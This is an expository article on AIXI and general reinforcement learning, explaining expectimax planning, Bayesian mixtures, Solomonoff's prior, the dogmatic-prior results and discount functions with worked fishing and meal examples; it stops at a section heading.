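# AIXI, general reinforcement learning and the study of how agents discount the future

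## Agents, environments and value in general reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents learn from reward. An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, takes an action, observes part of the result, and receives a reward, which is a number that measures how well it is doing. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. General reinforcement learning keeps this set-up but drops most of the usual assumptions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe the field's subject as the most general class of environments, those with only minimal structure. Its central model is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and researchers use it mainly as a theoretical upper limit on what any agent could achieve.

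An agent that acts over a long period needs a way to compare rewards now with rewards later. A discount function provides one by giving each future reward a weight. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, note that the trade-off between near and distant reward has no unique best solution when a task has no fixed end, so one has to choose a discounting scheme before asking which behaviour is best. Most work in reinforcement learning uses one convenient scheme. The general theory allows almost any weighting, so one can work out how the choice affects an agent's plans, whether it later keeps to them, and how much it explores.

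### The loop of action and percept

At each discrete time step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. The reward might come from a human supervisor, or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal. Theorists usually scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Rescaling bounded rewards in this way doesn't change which behaviour is best.

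The history is the sequence of all actions taken and percepts received so far. When the agent is about to act at step $t$, the history is $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. An environment $\mu$ gives a probability for each possible percept after every history and action:

$$\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t)$$

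In this theory, an environment is defined only by the probability of each percept given the history so far. The definition does not mention objects, physics or hidden variables, though hidden mechanisms of any kind may produce the probabilities. Together, a policy and an environment fix the probability of every possible history. This is the product of the probabilities of its actions under the policy and its percepts under the environment, each given what came before it.

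General reinforcement learning still makes the strong assumption that the agent is separate from the environment and affects it only through its actions. Leike points out that this is accurate for a program playing chess but often false for agents in the real world, because the computers they run on are part of the world they act on.

### What the Markov assumption buys

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes a good deal more. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the latest observation already contains everything that matters for what comes next:

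$$\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t) = \mu(e_t \mid o_{t-1}\,a_t)$$

In this setting researchers call the observation a state. Most Atari video games fit the definition if you treat the last four frames as a single observation. Supermarket shopping doesn't fit it, because you can't tell from the shelves what is missing at home and have to remember what you came for.

An agent in an MDP with a modest number of states revisits the same states, so it can try different actions in each one and compare the average results. Standard learning algorithms depend on this, and typically need to visit every state many times. When the whole history matters, no situation repeats, because the history grows longer at every step. Treating the entire history as the state formally restores the Markov property, but there are then infinitely many states and the agent visits each at most once, so it has nothing to average.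 It has to learn from experience in some other way, and AIXI does so by weighing hypotheses about the environment against the evidence.

The other loss is the guarantee that an agent can recover from its mistakes. An MDP is ergodic if, under every policy, the agent gets from any state to any other in a finite expected number of steps, so no mistake is permanent. For example, a player who loses an Atari game returns to the start and can try again, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff cannot recover.

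This severely limits what one can prove. Leike cites a 2009 bound by Auer and colleagues on regret, the reward a learning algorithm loses compared with the best policy. The bound grows in proportion to the diameter of the MDP, roughly the number of steps it takes to get from one state to any other. A single inescapable trap makes the diameter infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. A better algorithm would not help. If an agent must open one of two identical doors and one leads to a pit, then however it chooses, the pit can be placed so that the agent falls in at least half the time. More generally, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes objective optimality and convergence guarantees as difficult to prove for agents that cannot rely on the Markov property.

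### Value and its weights

The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards under that policy, given the history. For an agent at step $k$ it is

$$V^{\pi}_{k}(h_{<k}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\,\sum_{t=k}^{\infty} \gamma_t^k\, r_t \;\middle|\; h_{<k}\right]$$

In the discount weight $\gamma_t^k$, the lower index $t$ is the time at which the reward arrives, and the upper index $k$ is the time at which the agent assigns the weight. At step 3 the agent gives the reward of step 10 the weight $\gamma_{10}^3$, and at step 9 it gives the same reward the weight $\gamma_{10}^9$. The definition doesn't require any relation between these two weights. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) introduced this freedom in *General Time Consistent Discounting* to study agents whose discounting changes with age. Leike's thesis uses the simpler convention of one fixed weight per time step.

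Only the relative sizes of the weights at a given step affect how policies rank. Doubling all the weights doubles every policy's value and leaves the ranking unchanged. Leike, like Kim and Lee, therefore divides by the total weight, so that value always lies between 0 and 1.

Weights make it possible to compare agents whose total rewards would otherwise be infinite. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step does better than one that receives 1 at every second step, but both undiscounted sums are infinite, so their totals don't show the difference. If the weights have a finite total, the weighted sum of rewards of at most 1 can't exceed that total. The alternative is to keep the weights unchanged and allow only environments in which the total reward still to come shrinks to zero.

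Finite sums are not enough to guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Suppose an agent may press a button once, pressing it at step $t$ gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$, and nothing else gives any reward. With equal weights on all steps, no policy receives more than 1, but no policy is optimal, because pressing one step later always gives a little more and never pressing gives zero. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, an earlier version of their work, required only that the expected remaining value go to zero under each policy taken separately. The button example meets that condition even though it has no optimal policy. In the 2013 version, they require the remaining value to go to zero uniformly across all policies, which excludes the button example. Weights with a finite total satisfy this stronger condition in every environment. Under the stronger condition, Lattimore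 and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists when there are finitely many actions and observations and rewards are between 0 and 1.

### AIμ and the expectimax formula

AIμ is the agent that knows the true environment $\mu$ and follows a policy that maximises value in it. The true environment is rarely known in practice, so AIμ is mostly a benchmark, giving an upper bound on the value that a learning agent can achieve. It is also useful for studying discounting. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) chose it for their simulations in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* because they could study the effects of the discount function without the agent's uncertainty about its environment also affecting the results.

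The best value that AIμ can reach from history $h_{<k}$ has an explicit formula:

$$V^{*}_{k}(h_{<k}) = \lim_{m\to\infty}\; \max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\left[\sum_{t=k}^{m}\gamma_t^k\, r_t\right]\prod_{j=k}^{m}\mu(e_j \mid h_{<j}\,a_j)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The bracket holds the discounted reward of one complete course of events up to step $m$, and the product is the probability of that course, given the actions. The operators in front alternate between maxima and sums. Each maximum is the agent's choice of action, and each sum averages over the percepts that might follow, weighted by probability. The agent sees each percept before choosing its next action. The formula is called expectimax because it combines expectations with maxima. It resembles the minimax calculation of a chess program, with chance in place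 of the opponent. The weights $\gamma_t^k$ all have the same upper index $k$, so the agent plans its entire future with its current weights, even if it will use different ones later.

The formula has a small error in both Leike's thesis and *AIXIjs*, the introduction by Aslanides, Lamont and Leike to a browser-based simulator of these agents. Both end the product at the step of the reward it multiplies, so the sums over later percepts would count every early reward many times. The product has to run to the last step, $m$.

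In a two-step example of the formula, a fisher has two days left in the season. Staying in the home bay brings a reward of 0.5 today and 0.4 tomorrow, whatever gear the fisher uses. Sailing to the outer bank brings 0.2 today, but the fisher sees which fish are there and can choose tomorrow's gear to suit them.

| Running at the outer bank | Probability | Reward with the net | Reward with the line |
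|---|---|---|---|
| Herring | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Cod | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

Let today's weight $\gamma_1^1$ be 1 and tomorrow's weight $\gamma_2^1$ be 0.9. The calculation starts with the last decision. If herring are running the net is best, for a reward of 1.0, and if cod are running the line is best, for 0.5. The expected reward tomorrow is therefore $0.6 \times 1.0 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Now the first decision:

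- home bay: $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.86$
- outer bank: $0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.92$

AIμ sails out. The order of the operators matters. If the fisher had to choose the gear before seeing the fish, the net would be the better choice, with an expected reward of 0.6, and the trip would be worth only $0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.74$. The weights matter too. With the same fish but tomorrow's weight at 0.5, the home bay is worth more, at 0.70 against 0.60. The preference switches when tomorrow's weight is 0.75.

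A two-step plan can be worked out by hand. With two actions and two possible percepts at each step, a ten-step plan already has $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, possible courses of events, and simulators have to sample from them instead of listing them all.

### Samuelson's model, and pizza or Chinese food

The idea of adding up weighted rewards comes from economics. In 1937 Paul Samuelson published a five-page article, "A Note on Measurement of Utility", with what economists now call the discounted-utility model. In the discrete form that Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, give, a person at time $k$ values a stream of consumption $c_k, c_{k+1}, \dots$ at

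$$\sum_{t \ge k}\left(\frac{1}{1+\rho}\right)^{t-k} u(c_t)$$

where $u$ is the well-being that consumption brings at the time and $\rho$ is a constant discount rate. Computer scientists often credit Samuelson with a broader model in which the weight can be any function of the delay $t-k$. His own version was narrower. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, goes back to the original equations, which have exponential weights at a constant rate over a finite period, and argues that Samuelson cared about measuring utility and reached discounting only on the way there. He did not think people really behave like this, either. He called the assumption "completely arbitrary".

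One of the model's oddities is that well-being at one time does not depend on consumption at any other time. Frederick and colleagues give the example that, under the model, having eaten Italian last night should not affect your choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight. Samuelson himself later remarked that the wine you drank yesterday affects how you trade off wine against milk today.

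In general reinforcement learning, the reward may depend on the history. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a consumer who eats either pizza or Chinese food every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes having the same thing two evenings in a row.

| Previous evening | Reward for pizza | Reward for Chinese food |
|---|---|---|
| None (first evening) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Pizza | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Chinese food | 1.0 | 0.5 |

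No fixed utility for pizza could produce these numbers. Over two evenings with equal weights, pizza twice earns 1.7, Chinese food twice earns 1.3, and one of each earns 1.8 in either order. If the second evening has any lower weight, it is better to have pizza first. Over a longer run, starting with pizza and then alternating is best for any weights that never increase with delay. A reward of 1.0 is possible at most every other evening, and this plan earns it as early and as often as possible, with 0.8 on the evenings in between.

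Only the previous meal matters in this example, so the environment would be an ordinary MDP if the observation reported that meal. A consumer who tires of pizza after the fifth one in a month needs a longer memory. The history-based definition is more convenient here because it covers that case without a redesign of the state.

History-dependent rewards can also represent a preference for steady well-being over ups and downs, which Samuelson's sum cannot. But such rewards no longer measure only how good each moment is. For example, the environment might reduce the reward after a bad week because the agent dislikes volatility.

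The two-index weights $\gamma_t^k$ also allow a person's discounting to change with age. In Samuelson's model the weight depends only on the delay, so a person discounts next year by the same amount at six as at sixty. Lattimore and Hutter observe that children plan a few months or at most a few years ahead, while adults also think about retirement.

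## AIXI: a Bayesian agent over all computable environments

AIμ can plan because it knows the true environment. An agent without that knowledge can use the same formula if it replaces the true probabilities with its best guess. AIXI does this with a guess that covers every environment a computer program could produce.

### Averaging over candidate environments

The construction starts with a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments, meaning that its members can be arranged in a list, possibly an infinite one. Each candidate $\nu$ has a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$, the agent's degree of belief in it before any experience. The weights sum to at most 1.

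Write $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ for the probability that $\nu$ returns the percepts $e_1 \dots e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1 \dots a_t$. This is the product of the step-by-step probabilities $\nu(e_j \mid h_{<j}\,a_j)$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, because an environment doesn't predict what the agent will do. The mixture $\xi$ is the weighted average of the candidates:

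$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

As the history grows, Bayes' rule turns the prior weights into posterior weights:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}$$

A candidate environment gains weight if it assigned the actual percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it assigned them a lower one. If it assigned them zero probability, its weight drops to zero and stays there.

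The mixture gives a probability for every percept after every history, so it is itself an environment. AIξ is the agent that puts $\xi$ in the place of $\mu$ in the expectimax formula. Its estimate of a policy's value is the average of the policy's values in the candidate environments, weighted by current belief:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

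Suppose the fisher from the earlier example doesn't know how often herring run at the outer bank and has to choose the gear before sailing. There are three candidate environments, each with a fixed chance of herring on every trip and cod otherwise. On the first trip the fisher finds cod.

| Candidate | Chance of herring | Weight before | Chance of cod | Weight × chance of cod | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
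| Herring ground | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| Mixed ground | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Cod ground | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.5625 |

The products add up to 0.4, the probability the mixture had assigned to cod, and dividing each product by 0.4 gives the new weights. After the trip, the mixture's probability of herring falls from 0.6 to 0.325. The net's expected reward therefore also falls from 0.6 to 0.325, while the line's rises from 0.38 to 0.435, so a fisher who considers only the next catch switches from the net to the line. A day in the home bay would not have changed the weights, because all three candidates predict the same catch there.

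The example also shows how much the fisher loses by not knowing which candidate is true. A fisher who knew would earn 0.9, 0.5 or 0.48 on the first trip, or 0.695 on average, compared with 0.6 for a fisher who has only the mixture. Hutter proved the general result in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that the best value under a mixture never exceeds the weighted average of the best values in its members.

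### Solomonoff's prior

A Bayesian agent that knows nothing about its environment in advance still needs a set of candidate environments and a weight for each. Hutter thought that admitting every environment leads "at best to negative results", so he assumed only that the environment has some structure a program can describe. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so the class of such environments is countable.

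For the weights he used an idea that Ray Solomonoff had published in 1964 for predicting sequences. Fix a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program. Let $K(\nu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ behave like $\nu$. Solomonoff's prior gives each environment the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. This is a form of Occam's razor, since an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe starts with about a millionth of the weight. The mixture becomes

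$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

A second formula sums over programs directly:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:t})\,=\,e_{1:t}\dots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, and $U(p, a_{1:t})$ is the machine's output when it runs $p$ with the agent's actions as input. The sum is over the programs whose output begins with the percepts $e_{1:t}$. If you wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit, you would produce a particular program of length $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The formula therefore gives the probability that a random program reproduces what the agent has seen. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe the two definitions as equivalent but not necessarily equal. Both give a mixture over the whole class,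 but the exact probabilities may differ.

Some programs stop producing output partway through, and no general test can identify them all. The probabilities in $\xi$ can therefore add up to less than 1, and the missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies.

AIXI is AIξ with this mixture. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, which uses the name AIξ for it, gives a definition equivalent to this one:

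$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\bigl[r_k + \dots + r_m\bigr]\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}\dots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The maxima and sums over percepts are the same as for AIμ, and "arg max" picks the action that achieves the first maximum. The last sum replaces the true probabilities. AIXI needs no separate learning step, because a program that contradicts the history can't output $e_{1:m}$ and so drops out of the sum.

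### Three free choices

In the first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000), Hutter called the theory "parameterless". But fully specifying an AIXI agent still requires choosing the universal machine, the reward signal and the discount.

The choice of machine matters because program length depends on the programming language. If a language has a one-bit command for some bizarre environment, that environment gets a prior weight of one half. Hutter expected the choice to matter only slightly, which was too optimistic.

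The theory doesn't specify who or what sends the reward signal. AIXI has to learn what earns reward the same way it learns everything else. Hutter thought the goal of AI systems should be usefulness to people, but conceded that, outside special cases, nobody can write down the right utility function in advance.

The definition above uses a fixed lifetime $m$ instead of a discount function. Rewards up to step $m$ count fully, and later rewards count for nothing. In his second paper of 2000, Hutter called the choice of $m$ the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model. The cut-off keeps the sum of rewards finite, but somebody has to know $m$ in advance, and how long people are willing to run a system often depends on how well it performs. A discount function replaces the cut-off with weights that have a finite total, so the agent can value an endless future.

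Hutter also objected to geometric discounting, which shrinks the weight by a constant factor at each step, because it only brings in another horizon. He found weights that fall as a power of time more appealing, since they give a horizon that grows with the agent's age, and people of age $k$ rarely plan more than about $k$ years ahead. But he felt "uncomfortable" about limiting the horizon from the start. He was unsure whether any very large and simple lifetime would do, such as $2^{2^{16}}$ steps, a number with almost 20,000 digits, or whether the horizon would become a central problem for any universal agent. His 2002 paper added a discounted version because of the finite lifetime's disadvantages, yet *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) still allowed the reader to fix "any large finite lifetime". Later work usually treats a lifetime as one more discount function, with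 weights that drop to zero after step $m$.

### What AIXI provably achieves

The main positive result about learning is a limit on the mixture's total prediction error. The limit exists because the true environment $\mu$ is one of the terms in the mixture, so the mixture always gives the actual percepts at least $w(\mu)$ times their true probability. For a computable environment, Hutter showed that the expected squared errors of the one-step predictions, summed over all time, are at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant. If the shortest program for the environment has 1,000 bits, the limit is about 693 plus the constant.

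On-policy value convergence follows from this kind of argument. For any policy $\pi$ that the agent follows,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1. In other words, the agent's estimate of how well it will do becomes correct. Hutter's early argument covered only a bounded horizon. The proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* covers every discount function with one fixed weight per time step and a finite total.

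The result applies only to the policy that the agent follows. A fisher who always stays in the home bay learns exactly what the home bay is worth but nothing about the outer bank. If the fisher wrongly believes the outer bank is worse, no evidence will ever correct the mistake. Similarly, AIXI can predict its own future accurately while never trying a much better policy.

The second result is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proves by contradiction that AIξ is Pareto optimal. If another policy outperformed AIξ in this way, the sum of its values across environments, weighted by the prior, would be higher than AIξ's, because every weight is positive. But this sum is the policy's value under $\xi$, which AIξ already maximizes.

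He also proved a stronger, "balanced" version, which limits how much a rival can gain in one environment by doing worse in another. If the rival loses value in only one environment, its gain in any other is at most that loss times the weight of the first environment divided by the weight of the second. Under Solomonoff's prior, this ratio is 1,024 if the second environment's description is 10 bits longer, so a loss of 0.0001 in the first allows a gain of at most about 0.1 in the second.

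AIXI does not eventually do as well as AIμ in every computable environment. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent's long-run average reward approaches the optimum in every environment of a class if some single policy can achieve this. No policy can do so in the class of all computable environments, because the class contains traps like the two identical doors. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a longer account of the model, suggests instead that AIXI can be regarded as optimal by construction, just as statisticians accept the Bayesian solution to a gambling problem once they have accepted the prior, but this defence depends on how good the prior is.

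### Why these guarantees are weak

In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class, even one that always takes the same action, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish good policies from bad ones. If a policy and a rival ever differ, there is a first history after which they choose different actions. An environment can reproduce this history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action, and 0 forever otherwise. A short program can implement this environment, so it is in the class, and the rival does worse in it. Therefore no rival beats the first policy in every environment.

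Their other main result concerns the universal machine. For any computable policy $\pi$ they constructed a dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI obey $\pi$ out of fear. They start from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, and add an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but pays 0 for ever after the first deviation. They give this "hell" environment $1/\varepsilon$ times the weight of $\xi$. While the agent obeys, the two make identical predictions, so no experience can change their relative weights. Deviating is worth 0 if the threat is real and at most 1 if it isn't, for an expected value of at most

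$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

So AIXI follows the dogma as long as it expects to earn more than $\varepsilon$ by doing so. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it can keep following a policy forever if that policy reliably earns 0.02 out of a possible 1 at each step. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI earns a third of the available reward, which is less than it would earn by tossing a coin.

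They note an exception for an agent whose discount makes it care only about the next reward, which does succeed at predicting bits. This fits the condition in the theorem, because on the steps where the dogma prescribes a wrong prediction, such an agent soon expects almost nothing from obeying. It therefore deviates, and the first reward it gets that way refutes the threat. An agent with a longer view keeps making the wrong predictions to protect its future rewards.

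Another of their constructions works only if the agent's lifetime is finite. They scramble the machine's reading of the agent's first $m$ actions in every possible way at once, so that the first $m$ percepts in the resulting mixture don't depend on what the agent does. An agent with lifetime $m$ therefore regards all policies as equally good. The construction fails if the agent lives longer than the $m$ steps the machine was designed for.

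Solomonoff's method of pure prediction does not have this weakness, because changing the universal Turing machine adds at most a constant number of errors. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so evidence eventually overrides a bad prior. An agent's actions partly determine what it observes, so it may never see the evidence that would correct its prior.

The obvious remedy is to allow only natural universal machines, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". One proposal requires that the machine can imitate a standard machine with little extra code. Ten extra bits are enough for a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, so this requirement alone would exclude very little. One could also require that the standard machine can easily imitate the new one, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

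The same problem affects the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which is an agent's average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the top score by definition if the measure uses the same universal machine as AIXI. If the measure uses a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. These results prove that bad priors exist, but not that an ordinary programming language would produce one. They do rule out any guarantee that holds for every universal machine.

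### How far AIXI is from being computable

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves by contradiction that no program can compute AIXI's actions. If one could, another program could act as an environment that simulates AIXI, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions match the simulation, and gives a reward of 1 forever after the first mismatch. This environment is computable, so it has some positive prior weight $w$. AIXI would learn that its own policy brings no reward, and its estimate of that policy's value would fall below $w$. But deviating would be worth at least $w$, so AIXI would have to deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

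They then measured how uncomputable different versions are. In the table below, level 1 is computable. Level 2 is limit computable, which means a program can produce guesses that approach the right answer, though nobody can tell how close they are. Levels 3 and 4 are not even limit computable without an oracle that answers questions no program can, such as whether a given program will ever stop. The numbers are upper bounds, and "near-optimal" means within a fixed $\varepsilon$ of the best value.

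| Agent | Finite lifetime | Discounted infinite future |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original value function, optimal | 3 | 4 |
| AIXI, original value function, near-optimal | 2 | 3 |
| AIXI, recursive value function, optimal | 3 | 3 |
| AIXI, recursive value function, near-optimal | 2 | 2 |
| AIμ, optimal | 2 | 2 |
| AIμ, near-optimal | 1 | 1 |

With Hutter's original value function, replacing the finite lifetime with an endless discounted future makes the agent one level harder to compute, because that function counts rewards only in sequences of events that go on for ever, which is hard to check. The recursive value function counts each reward when it arrives, whether or not anything follows, so an endless future does not add a level. Requiring exact optimality adds another level, because two actions may have exactly the same value, and a program that compares ever-better approximations can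 never confirm a tie.

For any fixed lifetime, the optimal policy is a finite table, so some program prints it. The entries for a finite lifetime therefore refer to a single method that must work for any lifetime given as input.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* described AIXI as "only limit-computable". Later bounds support this description for near-optimal agents with a finite lifetime or the recursive value function. For some universal machines, the description is false for the original value function with infinite discounting, even for near-optimal agents. Limit-computable agents are still far from practical. In 2000 Hutter described a computable variant that is at least as good as any other agent limited to programs of $l$ bits and $t$ steps of computation per cycle. Its running time is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, and for programs of 1,000 bits $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$.

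### AIXI in recent work

In work from 2025 and 2026, AIXI still serves mostly as an upper limit. Genewein and colleagues say it relates to working AI systems as thermodynamics relates to building an engine. They call AIXI optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, though other agents may do better in a particular environment. They also suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as roughly approximating AIXI's predictor, with planning added on top. But they say that modern AI development has mostly not drawn on this theory, and they doubt that average performance over all computable worlds is the right measure for systems that have to work in ours.

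Genewein and colleagues repeat the usual reassurance about the choice of universal machine, that any one can simulate any other with constant overhead, but they allow that the choice may matter in practice. The dogmatic prior shows that, for an agent that acts, the choice can also matter in theory.

AIXI learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. Every other agent with an optimality proof in this general setting did the same until Kim and Lee presented one that predicts its future discounted reward directly, without simulating the environment. They prove that this agent eventually comes within any chosen margin of the optimum if its hypotheses include the true distribution of its own rewards and it sometimes acts at random.

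*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses the assumption that the agent is separate from its environment. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so it can't consider worlds that contain a copy of itself. The paper's agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, using a wider class of hypotheses in which they can model one another. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and cooperate.

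### Why a study of discounting can use AIμ

An AIXI agent's behaviour depends on both its beliefs and its discount weights, and it's hard to tell from its actions which one caused a change. For example, a fisher may switch from a net to a line because one catch of cod changed its beliefs, even though its discount weights stayed the same. An agent that gives up a long-term project may have learned something discouraging, or it may now weigh the future differently. An agent that never leaves a poor but steady source of reward may be short-sighted, or a bad prior may have made it too confident that the alternatives are worse.

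AIμ avoids this problem, which is why Lamont and colleagues chose it for their simulations. If two AIμ agents in the same environment differ only in their discount functions, any difference in their optimal plans comes from the discount. When the environment and the discount function are computable, a program can in principle find a near-optimal action by ignoring the part of the future whose total weight is too small to matter and searching the finite tree that remains. But AIμ has nothing to learn, so it can't be used to study how discounting affects exploration.

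## Discount functions and the effective horizon

AIμ agents that differ only in their discount functions can differ greatly in how far ahead they look. Researchers use about half a dozen of these functions.

### The discount matrix

At step $k$, when the agent is $k$ steps old, it assigns a weight $\gamma_t^k$ to the reward at each step $t$. Lattimore and Hutter put the weights $\gamma_1^k, \gamma_2^k, \gamma_3^k, \dots$ in column $k$ of a matrix, which they call a discount matrix. Entries with $t < k$ have no effect because those rewards are in the past.

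The entries can be any numbers from 0 to 1, but nearly all discount functions in use follow one of two patterns. In a sliding discount, the weights depend only on the delay $d = t-k$:

$$\gamma_{k+d}^{k} = \gamma_{1+d}^{1} \quad \text{for every age } k \text{ and delay } d$$

Samuelson's model has this form. In the other pattern, each time step has one fixed weight $\gamma_t$, which the agent uses at every age. The table below shows the top corner of one matrix of each kind. The first agent counts only the current reward and the next one, and the second counts all rewards up to step 3.

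| Step of the reward | Sliding, age 1 | Sliding, age 2 | Sliding, age 3 | Fixed, age 1 | Fixed, age 2 | Fixed, age 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the sliding matrix, each column is the previous one moved down a step. In the other, each row is constant.

Fixed weights can make an agent's attitude to delay depend on its age. Suppose the reward of step $t$ always has weight $1/t^2$. At age 1, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.8% as much as an immediate one. The figure rises to 25% at age 10 and 83% at age 100. A sliding discount can't produce this change, because a ten-step delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor at every age.

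Geometric weights fit both patterns. The sliding version $g^{t-k}$ differs from the fixed version $g^t$ only by the factor $g^k$, which is the same for all rewards the agent compares at step $k$.

Some discount matrices follow neither pattern. For example, a designer might want an agent whose geometric discount factor rises from 0.5 towards 0.99 as it ages. Hutter (2006) warns in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that an agent that adapts its geometric factor to its age can't keep its plans consistent.

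### Tail sums and the effective horizon

To measure how far ahead an agent looks, add up the weights it gives to all rewards from step $t$ onwards:

$$\Gamma_t^k = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma_i^k$$

With one fixed weight per time step the upper index makes no difference, and one can write $\Gamma_t$. The total weight at age $k$ is $\Gamma_k^k$, and the tail that begins $h$ steps later is $\Gamma_{k+h}^k$. If the total is finite, the effective horizon is the smallest $h$ at which the tail is no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the total:

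$$H_k(\varepsilon) = \min\left\{\,h \ge 0 \;:\; \frac{\Gamma_{k+h}^k}{\Gamma_k^k} \le \varepsilon\right\}$$

An agent can use the effective horizon to decide how much of the future to ignore. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, ignoring rewards beyond this horizon lowers the normalised value of any policy by at most $\varepsilon$. The policy with the highest value up to the horizon therefore has a normalised value over the whole future within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

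The effective horizon depends on $\varepsilon$, which varies between works. Hutter uses one half, so his effective horizon is the point where half of the discount weight remains. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* leaves $\varepsilon$ as a free parameter.

A reward beyond the effective horizon can determine what the agent does if it is large compared with the alternatives. With geometric weights and $g = 0.5$, half the weight is on the current reward, so the effective horizon for $\varepsilon = 1/2$ is a single step. But this agent prefers a reward of 1 in seven steps to a reward of 0.004 now, because the later reward has a discounted value of $0.5^7$, or about 0.008.

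Two other versions of the definition give odd results. In a 2016 master's thesis on AIXIjs, Aslanides divides the total weight the agent will have at age $k+h$ by its total weight at age $k$. With a sliding discount these totals are equal, so the ratio is always 1 and no horizon is long enough. The introduction on the simulator's website, by Aslanides and colleagues, compares the tail with $\varepsilon$ without dividing by the total. For the weights $0.99^t$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this gives a horizon of 916 steps at age 1, which shrinks by one at each step and reaches zero at step 917, even though the agent's attitude to delay stays the same.

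### Weights with a sharp cut-off

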